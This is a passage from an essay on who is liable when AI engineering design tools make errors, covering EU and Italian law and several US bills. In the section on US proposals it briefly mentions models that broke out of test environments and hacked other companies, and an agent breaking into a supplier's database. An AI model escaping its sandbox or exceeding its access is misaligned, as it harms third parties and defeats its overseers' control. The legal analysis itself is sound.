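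An undersized relief valve meets neither condition. A reactor design error could exceed the damage threshold and still not count because of where the risk comes from. Excluding such errors is defensible in a law about catastrophes, since engineering has its own regulators. But a firm that reads that a model passed its developer's safety evaluations learns almost nothing about the model's pressure calculations.

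### How far European law reaches

Contracts bind only the parties who sign them, so a contract between organisations does not bind a worker injured by a bursting vessel. In the EU, that worker may soon rely on the new Product Liability Directive, which European Parliament documents describe as common rules on compensation for people harmed by defective products. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Liability under the directive is strict. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that the injured person has to prove a defect and a causal link to the damage, but not fault.

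The Directive treats software, including cloud software, as a product and providers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). An AI design tool therefore falls within its scope, but the tool's output may not. The European Union's definition of a product includes digital manufacturing files, which contain the information needed to make a physical item by automatically controlling machinery or tools. IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, gives the example of files for 3D-printed goods, if they are supplied commercially. Information as such and bare source code are not products. If an AI made a valve's wall too thin, a file that drives a 3D printer would be a product, but a calculation sheet with the same error probably would not.

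The injured worker could still claim that the tool itself was defective. That would be difficult, because an engineer approved the erroneous output and the developer would point to its warning that users must check the output. No court has yet decided how much such a warning lowers the safety that people may expect of a design tool. A claim against the vessel's manufacturer would be much easier, since a vessel that bursts in normal use is plainly defective. The Directive gives the worker more options in principle, but the worker will probably still claim against the integrator first.

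The Directive gives the integrator very little protection. Only natural persons can claim under it, and it doesn't cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The loss of Sleipner A injured nobody, so its owners could not have used the Directive. A company in their position would have to rely on its contract with the AI supplier, and any cap on liability in that contract would limit what it could recover.

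The rules on evidence may change engineering practice more than the definition of a product does. Courts will be able to order a defendant to disclose evidence, and may presume that a product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply. An integrator that can't show what the AI produced, which version produced it and who checked it could lose a case for lack of records. Some of those records may be on the tool vendor's servers. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) gives makers of medical products advice that suits design tools just as well. It advises them to settle who can change each safety-critical digital element, who reviews its performance and who decides when to act, and to have contracts with developers that support this and guarantee access to the information needed to investigate a problem.

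Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer. A tool vendor that retrains a model on valve data might therefore replace the developer as the model's manufacturer, though it is unclear how much retraining would count as a substantial modification.

The rules will also take effect at different times in different countries. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in October that Germany had made significant progress with its national law while Spain was at an early stage. Ireland had published no draft by 4 December. The 1985 directive continues to apply to older products, so the old and new directives will run side by side for about ten years. In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed similar treatment of software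 and AI, but its consultation is open until January 2027 and its final report is due late that year.

The EU AI Act is less likely to apply to design tools. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* summarises the Act's high-risk category as AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products, AI that is itself such a product, and AI for listed purposes such as critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. An AI that opens a relief valve could well be a safety component, but an AI that only calculates the valve's size during design is not part of the installed equipment, so on an ordinary reading its provider has none of these duties. The duties have also been postponed to December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Separately, the Act requires developers of general-purpose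 models to give documentation to companies that build AI systems on them. This should help tool vendors, but engineers who use the tools receive only what the vendors pass on.

The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that might have made it easier to claim against developers. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, that the Parliament's centrist parties were divided over whether to revive such rules. Italy has acted alone, and since 30 September 2026 people harmed by an AI system there have been able to obtain evidence, benefit from a rebuttable presumption of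 causation and claim directly against the liability insurer.

### American proposals

No US federal law yet settles the question. The most ambitious proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) focuses on safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties, and refers to models that have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies.

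The liability clause seems to be meant for incidents like those. An agent that breaks into a supplier's database has clearly acted against a third party. But a wrong flow rate in a model's draft harms nobody until an engineer approves the design and a company builds it, so a court would have to read "action" very broadly to include the model's error. It is also unclear whether such an error would fall under the CLAIM Act, a Democratic draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the Act as clarifying liability when developers' agents cause harm.

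Bills that treat AI as a product are better suited to design errors. The AI LEAD Act would let private parties and attorneys general sue developers for defective design or failure to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A failure-to-warn claim could suit cases like Ariane, where a supplier knows of a limit that the customer is unaware of.

The RISE Act, which a Republican senator introduced in 2025, took the opposite approach. VentureBeat (2025) described it as a conditional shield against lawsuits for developers who publish information about their models' training and specifications. The shield covered cases in which a licensed professional uses the AI to serve a client, so it would have applied to many engineering firms. Engineers would have received better documentation, but they could no longer have shared liability with the developer.

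### Whether developers should answer for more

The best argument for moving responsibility to developers is that they control the model and see far more of its mistakes than any one firm does. Suppose a model confuses absolute pressure with gauge pressure (which excludes atmospheric pressure) in one calculation out of 2,000. A firm that does 500 such calculations a year will see the error about once every four years and will probably dismiss it as a one-off mistake. Across 400 such firms, the error would occur about 100 times a year. A developer that collected reports would notice the pattern and could correct the model for everyone. Without the developer's help, each firm would have to find the problem and build its own check.

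The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, bases its proposals on this kind of control. Its model bill for US states (Future of Life Institute (2026)) would treat frontier developers as the manufacturers of their models, because liability is not currently aligned with the ability to prevent foreseeable harm. According to the group's summary (Future of Life Institute (2026)), the bill would also void contracts that shift a developer's liability onto other businesses. This would remove the clauses that developers now rely on.

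However, only the integrator knows how the AI will be used. No developer could have known that the plant's control valve can pass 26,000 kg of gas an hour. If developers had to pay for such mistakes, they would have to inspect every customer's plant, charge for the risk or forbid the work. Google Cloud's clause on high-risk activities suggests that forbidding the work is the easiest of the three. The integrator would also have less reason to do the one-hour calculation that catches the error.

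The model bill tries to deal with this by basing each company's share on its contribution to the harm. But it would also let courts hold the companies jointly and severally liable, so the injured person could collect the whole sum from any of them. Suppose a court awards $10 million and attributes 80% to the integrator and 20% to the developer. If the integrator is bankrupt, the developer pays all $10 million, including $8 million for decisions it could not see. This protects the injured person very well, but it also makes the richest company in the chain the insurer of every small design office that uses its model. A developer could escape liability if someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably, but an engineering vendor's instructions and reference documents would almost certainly be foreseeable.

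Both sides have some reason to want more information shared. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues from cases in nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to claims. The US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that defendants as well as claimants can benefit from records of a defensible process. Ryan and colleagues argue that a court would find it hard to call an integrator negligent if its safety case shows that it diligently assessed the risks and followed good practice. That protection is weaker under strict liability, where a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was diligent.

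Companies may still prefer not to disclose known faults, because a written list would show what they knew. Some industries therefore make disclosure compulsory. If a supplier to a US nuclear plant learns of a defect in a safety-related component that could create a substantial safety hazard, it must report the defect to the regulator. A developer that discovered the confusion about pressure would probably correct it in the next version, but it might never tell the 400 firms to recheck the valves they had already sized unless a contract required it.
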